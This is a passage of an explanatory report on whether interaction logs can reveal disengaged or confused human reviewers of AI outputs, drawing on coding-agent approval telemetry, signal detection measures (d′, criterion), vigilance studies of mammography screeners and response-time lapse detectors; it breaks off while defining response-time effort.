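# Detecting Disengaged or Confused Reviewers of AI Outputs from Interaction Logs

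## What is reviewer disengagement, and what does an interaction log record?

Organisations that use AI systems often ask a person to review an output, such as a diagnosis, a letter or a change to a computer program, and to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Reviewer disengagement means going through the steps of this review without examining the content enough to find the errors that the task requires finding. It is hard for others to see because a disengaged reviewer still opens each item and enters a decision. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of the reviewer's keystrokes, clicks, scrolling, edits and decisions in the software. Employers and researchers want to know whether they can use this log to identify reviewers who have stopped checking, or who are checking but do not understand what is on the screen.

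### One approval, event by event

AI coding agents are programs that write code and run commands with little human involvement. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe a typical moment in working with one. Partway through a task the agent stops and asks for permission to run a command or modify the code, and the developer approves or refuses. Suppose the agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and it wants to edit one file. Anthropic documents what the program can send to an employer's monitoring system. With the relevant options on, a single approval leaves roughly this trail (the times are invented):

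| Clock | Record | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | User prompt | Length of the developer's request; the text itself only if someone has turned that option on |
| 10:14:03 | Model request | Which model, how much text it read and wrote, how long it took |
| 10:14:31 | Wait for permission | Duration of 4,200 milliseconds, the decision ("accept"), the source of the decision |
| 10:14:35 | Tool decision | Timestamp, name of the tool ("Edit"), "accept", and the source again, here "user_temporary" |
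| 10:14:35 | Tool execution | Duration of the edit, and whether it succeeded |
| 10:14:35 | Lines of code | Number of lines added and removed |

The third row gives the review time, which is how long the program waited between showing an item and receiving the reviewer's decision. During a longer wait, the reviewer could have been reading the change, answering a colleague or fetching coffee, and none of these records shows which lines they looked at.

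An "accept" with the source "user_temporary" can mean either that a person approved one edit or that they chose to let the agent edit freely for the rest of the session. After the second choice, the log normally records later accepted edits with the source "config", which marks decisions the program made without asking anyone. An analyst who counts acceptances but ignores the source could credit a developer with dozens of approvals that no human gave.

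### Four explanations for a quick yes

Suppose the edit was wrong and the developer accepted it after 4.2 seconds. The developer may have been disengaged. They may instead have been confused, having noticed something that did not fit or failed to understand the change, and accepted it without resolving the problem. They may also have reviewed it properly but lacked the skill to see the fault. Or they may have reasonably decided that a change to a throwaway script needed only four seconds of review.

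In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that fits each explanation. They interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, then had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the supplied checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome.

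The best candidates for disengagement are the 6 tasks in which participants relied on the mandatory check alone, and perhaps some of the 23 in which they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One interviewee described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked, which would look busy in a log. One confused participant understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code and ran the test cases anyway. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

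Deliberate light checking is hard to classify, because whether it counts as a lapse depends on what the task required, and a log of the reviewer's actions does not contain that. One participant said that the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem to need much effort. Checking lightly for that reason would be good judgement on a real low-stakes task, but it looks like disengagement in an experiment about finding defects, even though the participant's keystrokes would be the same in both cases.

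The four also overlap, since someone who cannot follow the code may well stop trying. Their effects on the log are not consistent either. Confusion can lengthen a review, just as careful reading does, or shorten it if the reviewer gives up. Dissanayake and colleagues note that in their own data, little activity may reflect active reasoning and frequent activity may be superficial, so they do not claim to detect inner states.

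The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A disengaged reviewer may need a break or a shorter queue, a confused reviewer may need an explanation, and an unskilled reviewer may need training or other work. A reviewer who sensibly skimmed a trivial change needs no remedy.

### Why the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence

Organisations and lawmakers treat human review as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly to work out what such oversight would have to involve. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, signing off every output is not effective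 oversight if it does not stop bad outputs. Gaube and colleagues also warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, similarly contrasts meaningful oversight with a procedural formality in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It adds that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Officers who had stopped thinking would often agree with the tool, but so would careful officers with an accurate tool, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

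Agents probably make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving an agent's actions has to judge each step as an expert would, track a multi-step plan, and pursue their own goal at the same time. After enough prompts, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The survey by Wu and colleagues, which covered 203 developers, gives some idea of how common this is. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the rest the figure was 67%, a difference well within chance. So carefulness in one kind of review was not much of a guide to carefulness in another, even for the same person. In addition, 69% agreed that line-by-line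 review could not keep up with the volume of generated code. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so many of these developers may have no usable trail at all. (These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may well overstate how carefully they review.)

### Review as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) had already developed this idea for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. This works only if a cue is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly.

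In one of the Python tasks, the agent's code added up a customer's bill but ignored refunds. A disengaged reviewer probably never notices that line, while a confused or unskilled one may read it without recognising the defect. In 35 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a test with a visibly wrong result, but in 5 of those 35 they did not recognise what it meant. If the interface had hidden the code, paying more attention would not have helped, and missing the defect would be little evidence about the reviewer.

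Signal detection theory also supplies a way of scoring reviewers. Every output is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it through. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the reviewer flags it when the evidence passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

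d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of how readily they flag. When d′ is 0, the reviewer flags both kinds equally often. The second number, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging. It is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative if they are eager to. Both formulas assume, as a convenient approximation, that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

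Three invented reviewers show why the hit rate is not enough:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

B and C each miss half of the wrong outputs. But B can tell wrong from correct exactly as well as A can, and simply demands much more evidence before objecting. There are ordinary reasons for that. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance, and the EDPS mentions operators who fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. B is a reluctant reviewer, which is a fifth possibility beyond the four above, and closer attention would not fix it. C has a real problem with telling good outputs from bad, though d′ cannot show whether the cause is disengagement, confusion, lack of skill or a decision to check lightly.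 (The same ambiguity arises when hits fall over a long session, since a reviewer may be seeing less or demanding more.)

d′ is undefined for the reviewer who worries organisations most, the one who accepts everything, because with no hits and no false alarms both z values are infinite. A common fix is to add half an item to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances) before computing the rates. This works tolerably when wrong and correct outputs are equally numerous, but in real queues errors are usually the minority. After the fix, someone who accepts all of 10 wrong and 90 correct outputs gets a d′ of about 0.85, which looks like modest ability even though they never flagged anything.

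All of these scores also require knowing which outputs were wrong. The approval log in the example has no column for this, so an organisation has to find out separately, for instance by putting known mistakes into the queue.

### From raw events to a claimed state of mind

A detector is a model that infers a mental state or the quality of a review from log data. Software records raw events, an analyst turns them into features (numbers such as average review time), and a rule or statistical model turns the features into a score. Somebody then gives the score a name like "disengaged".

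Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) lay out most of these steps in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They built a code completion tool called Clover, which suggests one line at a time, and analysed its use by 55 students in a first-year programming course. The raw events included the display of a suggestion and the student's response, which could be pressing Tab to accept it, typing it out by hand, editing or deleting it after accepting, or ignoring it. They used these events to calculate features such as dwell time (from display to the first response) and the tab-accept rate (Tab acceptances divided by suggestions displayed). Clover also included attention checks, which a student failed by accepting a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as a line that counts down when the student needs to count up.

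Students with higher tab-accept rates failed far more of these checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering). The correlation for dwell time was only −0.26. The first correlation is high partly because a student who presses Tab at nearly everything will accept wrong lines along with right ones, and each wrong acceptance counts toward both the tab-accept rate and the failed checks. In signal detection terms, a high tab-accept rate could reflect poor discrimination or just a strict criterion for rejecting, and the correlation does not separate them. Hutchison and colleagues treat failed checks as a sign of potential misuse but not as a measure of critical engagement, partly because students who failed more checks did only slightly worse on the programming task.

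A detector can be much cruder than this. Wu and colleagues needed to remove careless answers from their survey, so they plotted completion times, saw two clusters, and dropped the 251 responses from their community channel that took under 13 minutes. The filter is probably sensible, but they chose the cut-off from the shape of the distribution and had no independent labels showing who had been careless.

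That independent label is the ground truth. For reviewers, it comes from three main sources, which measure slightly different things. Dissanayake and colleagues collected versions of all three.

- Self-report is cheap and can mislead badly. Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked did better, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but mainly as a comparison of a person with their own usual rating.
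- Observers can label what a reviewer did, from recordings or transcripts. They see behaviour and have to guess at the thinking behind it, and they disagree with each other.
- Caught and missed errors are the closest to what an organisation cares about. They do not explain a miss, though, and they depend heavily on the error: the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One miss on the hardest task says almost nothing about the person.

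Researchers mostly report a detector's accuracy with two statistics. Kappa measures agreement with the ground truth beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers also use it to measure agreement between human observers. When two coders on Dissanayake and colleagues' team independently labelled the same sample of messages and test code, they agreed 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.63 in a version that gives partial credit for near misses. Noise in such labels carries over to any detector trained on them.

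AUC, which some researchers write as A′, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC and kappa can give very different impressions of the same detector. Say 50 of 1,000 reviews are disengaged, and a detector flags 40 of those 50 along with 190 of the other 950. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, its AUC is about 0.88, which sounds strong. But it agrees with the ground truth on only 80% of reviews, while a rule that never flagged anyone would agree on 95%. Its kappa is 0.22, and 190 of its 230 flags are on reviews where the reviewer was engaged.

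## Does reviewers' accuracy fall over a session, and would a log show it?

Regulators often assume that professional inspectors get worse as a session goes on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites rules that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes and cervical screening staff one every 10 to 15. The assumption comes from research on the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare targets over the course of a monitoring task. If people who review AI outputs decline in the same way, an organisation might hope to see it in the log as a change in review time.

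### The clock experiments

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, even though they were extensively trained and obviously motivated. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find out why. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe the test he built in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For two hours, an observer watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once.

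Observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for the US military. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, so asking reviewers to concentrate probably won't help much.

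Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline. On the overload account, watching for a rare signal is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than the observer can restore it. On the underload account, so little happens that the observer's attention drifts. Overload fits the finding that the decline is steeper when events come quickly, when the signal is faint and when observers have to hold a comparison in memory. The benefit of feedback fits underload better, since feedback gives the observer no rest.

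Experiments disagree on whether complexity worsens the decline. When observers monitored three displays at once, the decline began with the first signals. But another series of experiments, with 6 to 36 signal sources, found little or no decline over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. The difference matters because an overloaded reviewer needs fewer items an hour, while an underloaded one may need more to do.

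### Seeing less or flagging less

A falling hit rate can come from a lower d′ or a higher criterion. In experiments from 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose while d′ held steady, but J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell.

One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that observers become more reluctant to report a signal when events are slow, and lose discrimination when events are fast. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. But Broadbent and Gregory then ran an experiment with a flash every 3.5 seconds and still found no fall in d′, the measure of discrimination. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for falling discrimination more broadly, partly because observers in many of these studies raised so few false alarms. Of the recent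 experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review, one found a higher criterion, lower discrimination and more lapses of attention. Later experiments using the same method found only the higher criterion and the lapses to be robust.

Reviewers who stop reading for part of a session can appear both worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (lower d′) and more reluctant to flag (higher c). Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones when reading, but accepts everything unread for a quarter of the session. The overall rates fall to 60% and 7.5%, so d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.69 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59, even though the reviewer's skill and threshold are unchanged while reading.

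### A million mammograms

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks in which missing a signal did no harm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues searched a medical database and found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, only four of which had tested it in real work. They then ran the largest such test by number of patients, using the log of the English breast screening programme.

Two experts examined each woman's mammograms, and each decided whether to recall her for further tests, the equivalent of flagging an output. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. The screening software stored the time of every decision, and the researchers treated 20 minutes without one as a break, because an expert would very rarely take that long over one case. Cut-offs of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes gave much the same pattern.

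The programme also has good ground truth, which most review logs lack. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and symptoms revealed cancer in a further 2,046 within three years. The researchers could therefore check what the experts missed as well as what they flagged.

| Position since the last break | Mean reading time | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th woman | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
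| 200th woman | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

By the 200th case, experts were working about 25% faster and recalling about 30% fewer women. Sensitivity, the medical name for the hit rate, did not change significantly, and the fall was mostly in recalls of healthy women. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. A manager who saw only the experts' speed and recall rate might well suspect that they had stopped looking properly.

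The later cases were probably not easier than the earlier ones, because the data came from a trial in which two experts read some batches in opposite orders. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) explains that two experts who read a batch in the same order might both be at their worst for the same women. Using opposite orders was meant to catch more cancers, but it did not. Both experts sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, even though one expert's last cases were the other's first. The same changes appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so they do not come from fast readers choosing long sessions.

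Breaks partly reversed the pattern. Experts' recall rate started at about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. In this log, the freshly rested reviewers were slow and cautious, flagged the most, and raised the most false alarms.

The English data rule out a collapse in detection, but "no significant change" is still compatible with a modest loss. For each five extra cases since a break, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded from the 10th case to the 200th, the odds fall by about 7%, with an interval from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%.

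### A small loss in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found a modest loss of accuracy. They analysed 2,937,312 readings of mammograms from 610,104 women by 148 Norwegian radiologists, and treated a gap of 15 minutes as a break. The table gives their estimates for three positions in a batch. The last two columns are calculated from their hit and false alarm rates using the signal detection formulas.

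| Position | Median reading time | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 35 seconds | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 27 seconds | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 23 seconds | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |

At the 200th case, the radiologists flagged 3.6 cancers per 1,000 readings, about 10% fewer than at the 10th. That drop is well within the English range, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Throughout, d′ (the ability to tell cancers from normal cases) barely changes, while c (the reluctance to flag a case) rises.

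The Norwegian estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the hit rate leaves out cancers that both missed. The order of cases was also not random. Radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the first three cases after a break, and 47.7 per 1,000 in "batches" of a single case. Backmann and colleagues think this happened because radiologists sometimes told the next reader about suspicious images.

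They dropped the first three positions from their models, but if some forewarned cases came later in the batch, part of the apparent decline comes from the cases rather than the readers. An analyst would face the same problem with any queue of AI outputs where reviewers can choose what to look at first.

### A higher threshold and a shorter search

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain both sets of results with the multiple-decision model, which Wolfe and colleagues developed to explain why people miss rare targets in search tasks such as baggage screening. In this model, the searcher takes in the whole image at a glance, picks out a region and compares the evidence there with a threshold. The searcher reports a target if the evidence passes the threshold, and otherwise checks other regions until further search no longer seems worthwhile.

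The model has two settings: how much evidence a person needs before flagging a case, and how soon they stop searching. After a long run of normal cases, people expect the next one to be normal too, so they need more evidence to flag it and stop searching sooner. Review times and flags both fall, but d′ can stay the same.

A shift of this kind can still let more errors through. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong, first with an early-session threshold and then with a late-session one:

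| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Correct decisions | 890 | 925 |

Discrimination is unchanged, and the reviewer makes more correct decisions in total. But the reviewer also misses ten more errors, a 50% increase, while raising 45 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a missed error is less than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a missed cancer or security flaw is almost certainly worse than that. An analyst with no ground truth would see only that flags had dropped from 170 to 115, and a careful reviewer would produce the same drop if the AI system had started making fewer mistakes.

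Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts missed few extra cancers, if any, because they were recalling women very freely to begin with, so a stricter threshold mostly excluded women with minimal signs of cancer. English experts also spent longer on each case than Norwegian ones, and experts can sometimes tell that an image contains an abnormality within a quarter of a second, which would make a shorter search less harmful to accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after the fact and accept that others could fit. The two countries also differ in their screening intervals and in the women's risk of cancer.

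### Who sets the pace

The clock observers had only a moment to notice a double jump of the hand, whereas the breast screeners could look at a mammogram until they decided. This difference probably matters for AI review. The breast screeners also had considerable freedom over when to take breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that fits this explanation. It found limited evidence of a decline at low and medium workloads, but a decline developed when images came at a high rate.

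An earlier re-analysis of laboratory studies includes a more dramatic case. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, found that sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans. The software had scrolled through those scans at a fixed speed. (The other studies in the re-analysis differed in the type of image and the readers as well, so the fixed speed may not be the whole reason.)

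Most approval of AI outputs is closer to mammography in this respect, because the request waits until somebody answers it. A person who watches an agent in real time, ready to interrupt, is more like the radar operator. Reviewers of AI outputs also vary far more than breast screeners, who must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year to keep their role. The English result is therefore only weak evidence that a novice clearing a long queue under time pressure would stay accurate.

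### Fatigue in people who check AI outputs

Research on people who review AI outputs has concentrated on how demanding the work is. The most relevant experiment is *When Help Hurts: Verification Load and Fatigue with AI Coding Assistants*, which Fan, Liu and colleagues presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks. The experiment compared inline suggestions, a chat window, structured prompting and no AI, using the same language model for all three kinds of assistance.

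Assistance lowered workload, sped up the tasks and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue rose from task to task. To explain the rise, Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load" from events that software can record: failures, time to the first compile, churn (code written and then reworked), pauses and switches. The index statistically accounted for some of the rise (partial mediation).

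This is the closest thing here to a log-based measure of reviewer fatigue, and it is useful for comparing interfaces, but it has problems as a detector of individual fatigue. A hard task can cause both more failures and more fatigue, so failures could predict fatigue without causing it. A pause could be careful thought. The experiment also covered only one session, apart from a small check the next day. Most importantly, the index was tied to how participants felt, and a rise in fatigue does not show that they missed more errors in the last task than in the first.

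Other recent studies have also found that checking is tiring, though findings differ somewhat on whether AI adds to the total workload. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), developers trying to understand code had a higher workload with an AI assistant than without one, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. They had to follow the code and also compare the assistant's answers with their own understanding. The extra workload persisted after the assistant was removed, which suggests it was more than the effort of operating a tool.

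Fan and colleagues' experiment found a lower workload, but the task was different. An assistant that writes code takes over part of the job. Someone trying to understand existing code still has to understand it, and also has to check the assistant's explanations.

The workplace evidence is weaker. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described having to work harder with AI: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". This person was tired from checking thoroughly. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reported on research linking mental exhaustion to using too many AI tools that need human oversight.

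These reports make Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's warning about approval fatigue more believable. But load and fatigue are different from a vigilance decrement, and showing a decrement requires counting the errors that people catch early and late in a session. Such counts exist for breast screening, covering more than a million women, but none of these AI studies reports anything comparable.

### What a speed-up can tell an analyst

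Reviewers' times often change over a session, but the direction of the change is a poor guide to accuracy. Observers in laboratory vigils generally respond more slowly as they detect fewer targets, while experts reading mammograms get faster. Laboratory response times measure the delay in noticing a flash, whereas review times mostly measure time spent searching. An analyst who applied the laboratory rule that slowing down means fading attention would have concluded that the English experts were becoming more alert throughout the morning.

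The opposite rule, that speeding up means fading attention, is no more reliable. In the radiology re-analysis, readers sped up by 9% to 23% in every study with timing data. Over 27 mammograms, their sensitivity rose by 15 percentage points and their false alarms fell by 8. Over 60 bone x-rays, sensitivity barely changed and false alarms fell by 27 points. Readers also sped up in the CT study with the 41-point drop. The studies were small and a large share of their images were abnormal, so the exact figures matter less than the range of outcomes that accompanied faster reading.

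An analyst should also check whether reviewers sped up only because they flagged less, since a flag usually takes longer to enter than an acceptance. In the English data, that can't be the main cause. Mean reading time fell by 18.6 seconds while the recall rate fell by 1.42 percentage points, so each avoided recall would have had to save about 22 minutes to explain the drop. Experts were therefore spending less time on ordinary cases. But shorter reading may explain little of any harm, since Backmann and colleagues estimated that reading time accounted for only 17% of the effect of batch position on detected cancers.

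Ground truth would show whether accuracy falls across a large group of reviewers, but rarely whether it falls for one person. Suppose an expert's sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, as in Norway between the 10th and 200th cases. An 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the usual statistical standard, would require about 1,250 cancers read early in a session and another 1,250 read late. An English expert who reads the minimum of 5,000 cases a year sees about 50 cancers, so collecting enough would take 50 years. Errors in AI outputs are often more common than that, so collecting enough of them would take less time, but a small decline in one reviewer would still be hard to establish.

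If a reviewer speeds up during a session, it is reasonable to check what they are missing, particularly if they are also flagging fewer items. But these changes are weak evidence of disengagement, because the average English screening expert also sped up and flagged less over a session, with no significant drop in cancers detected. A review time too short for anyone to have read the output is much stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's earlier speed.

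## What can response times and typing rhythm reveal about attention and fatigue?

A very short review time can show that nobody read the output, but most reviews take longer. Analysts would also like to learn from ordinary review times by spotting when a person's timing departs from their usual pattern. Psychologists can do this in the laboratory to a limited extent, and their best results come from tasks far more monotonous than reviewing.

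### Pressing the same key hundreds of times

One of the strongest demonstrations is *Real-time triggering reveals concurrent lapses of attention and working memory* (deBettencourt, Keene and colleagues, 2019). Participants saw six coloured shapes at a time, with a new set every 0.8 seconds. They pressed one key for circles, which made up 90% of the sets, and another for squares. They got 96% of the circles right but 50% of the squares. Pressing the circle key had become a habit, so a person whose attention had lapsed could keep pressing it correctly until a square appeared. Similarly, an inattentive reviewer can keep accepting outputs that happen to be correct.

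People sped up before these lapses, probably because they were pressing from habit instead of identifying each shape first. In one version of the task, their response times over the three sets before an error on a square averaged 309 milliseconds, compared with 363 milliseconds before a correct response.

deBettencourt and colleagues then used this speed-up to catch poor attention as it happened. Their program tracked each person's mean response time and its standard deviation. When the last three responses averaged more than one standard deviation faster or slower than the mean, the program interrupted with a memory test on the colours in the next set. It did this only if the recent responses were all correct, so that mistakes could not explain the result. The 23 participants remembered 2.10 of the six colours after fast runs and 2.26 after slow ones.

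That difference is real but small, at about 7%, and finding it took more than 50 tests of each kind per person. In two earlier experiments, the correlations between response time and memory across trials were 0.01 and 0.03. In a later experiment, fast runs did not predict how precisely people remembered a single colour. So response speed carries some information about attention on average, but almost none about any particular moment.

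Slow responses can also be a warning sign. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* traces this idea to the psychologist Bills, who noticed that people doing repetitive mental work sometimes took more than twice their average time to respond, and did so more often as the work went on. Bills called these slow responses "blocks" and thought of them as brief rests. If people speed up during some lapses and slow down during others, their response times may become more erratic while their average hardly changes. That fits *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*, which reports that response times vary more when people say their thoughts were elsewhere, with no consistent shift in the mean.

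Attempts to replicate the link between speed and mind wandering (thinking about something unrelated to the task) have had mixed results, according to a review by Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht (2024), *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks*. An early experiment with 22 students found that people sped up before errors and before mind wandering they were unaware of. A re-analysis of data from 386 people confirmed the link with errors, but speeding up did not consistently predict off-task thoughts. In another experiment, a sudden slowing predicted them instead.

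The same three researchers later tested the triggering method on 58 people in *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers* (2025). Fast runs predicted both weaker memory and more reports of mind wandering, after the researchers adjusted for people's tendency to present themselves favourably. The two measures agreed less well among people who claimed many socially desirable traits. This is a problem for training a detector on employees' own reports, because employees have an obvious reason to say they were paying attention.

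deBettencourt and colleagues suggest that continuous monitoring of attention could be useful in air traffic control. But Shelat and colleagues point out that methods based on response times have to be built into a monotonous task. They also note that quick errors can come from impulsiveness, or from a deliberate preference for speed over accuracy.

### Reading at one's own pace

Reading is closer to what reviewers do. In *Catching the mind in flight* (Franklin, Smallwood and Schooler, 2011), students read a 5,000-word Sherlock Holmes story one word at a time, pressing the space bar for each new word. A program analyzed reading times only in passages full of long or unfamiliar words, where attentive readers slow down. It classed students as mind wandering if their average time over the last ten words fell below 0.55 times their average so far, and as attentive if it was between 1.3 and 1.75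 times that average. The program then interrupted them with a question about where their attention had been.

The classifications matched the students' answers 72.0% of the time, against 49% expected by chance, for a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.45. In a second group of 21 students, who read without interruptions, the more often the program classed a student as mind wandering, the worse that student tended to do on a comprehension test (correlation −0.54).

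These results are good, but they come from a few carefully chosen moments. The program made only about 11 usable classifications per student in a session of roughly 50 minutes, because it required both a hard passage and an extreme change of speed. The students were also reading in a very unusual way.

On ordinary pages, mind-wandering had the opposite effect on speed. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, in *Eye movements during mindless reading*, found that people's eyes rested longer on words when their minds wandered. Franklin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Tapping through single words may resemble the repetitive key-pressing tasks, where lapses make people faster. Or hands may speed up when they move out of habit, while eyes slow down. Reviewers don't have to tap through an AI-written report word by word, so the result for ordinary pages is probably the better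 guide to reviewing. An analyst who treated fast reading as the warning sign could easily flag attentive reviewers instead of distracted ones.

The two studies agree that attentive readers slow down for difficult words much more than inattentive readers do. This difference may be more useful than overall speed. In principle, an analyst could check whether a reviewer's times rise with the difficulty of the outputs.

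Mills and D'Mello used this idea to build a detector in *Toward a Real-time (Day) Dreamcatcher*. They measured "decoupling", the gap between a standardised reading time and the standardised difficulty of the text. A reader who is one standard deviation faster than average on a paragraph one standard deviation harder than average scores 2.

Mills and D'Mello had 318 participants read texts of about 1,500 words on research methods, a sentence or a paragraph at a time. Six times per text, a beep prompted participants to report whether they had been mind wandering, and they answered yes 31.3% of the time. The detector used reading time, decoupling and four measures of the text. The researchers tested it on each participant after training it on all the others.

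| Information used | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time and decoupling | 0.560 | 0.122 |
| The text alone | 0.591 | 0.115 |
| Best combination of both | 0.609 | 0.207 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so even the best version is weak. It detected 57% of the mind wandering and raised false alarms on 35% of the rest, so about 43% of its flags were correct, compared with 31% if it had flagged at random. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Mills and D'Mello chose the features and model type by their performance on the held-out readers.

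The second row of the table is the most worrying for an employer because it shows that knowing only what people were reading was about as useful as knowing their reading times. A similar detector for reviewers might mostly identify tedious outputs and flag whoever received them.

### Answers too fast to be genuine

Test designers have a more modest measure, called response-time effort. They set a guessing threshold for each question, which is the shortest time in which somebody could plausibly have read and considered it. A person's response-time effort is the share of questions on which they took at least that long:

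response-time effort = items answered at or above the threshold / all items answered

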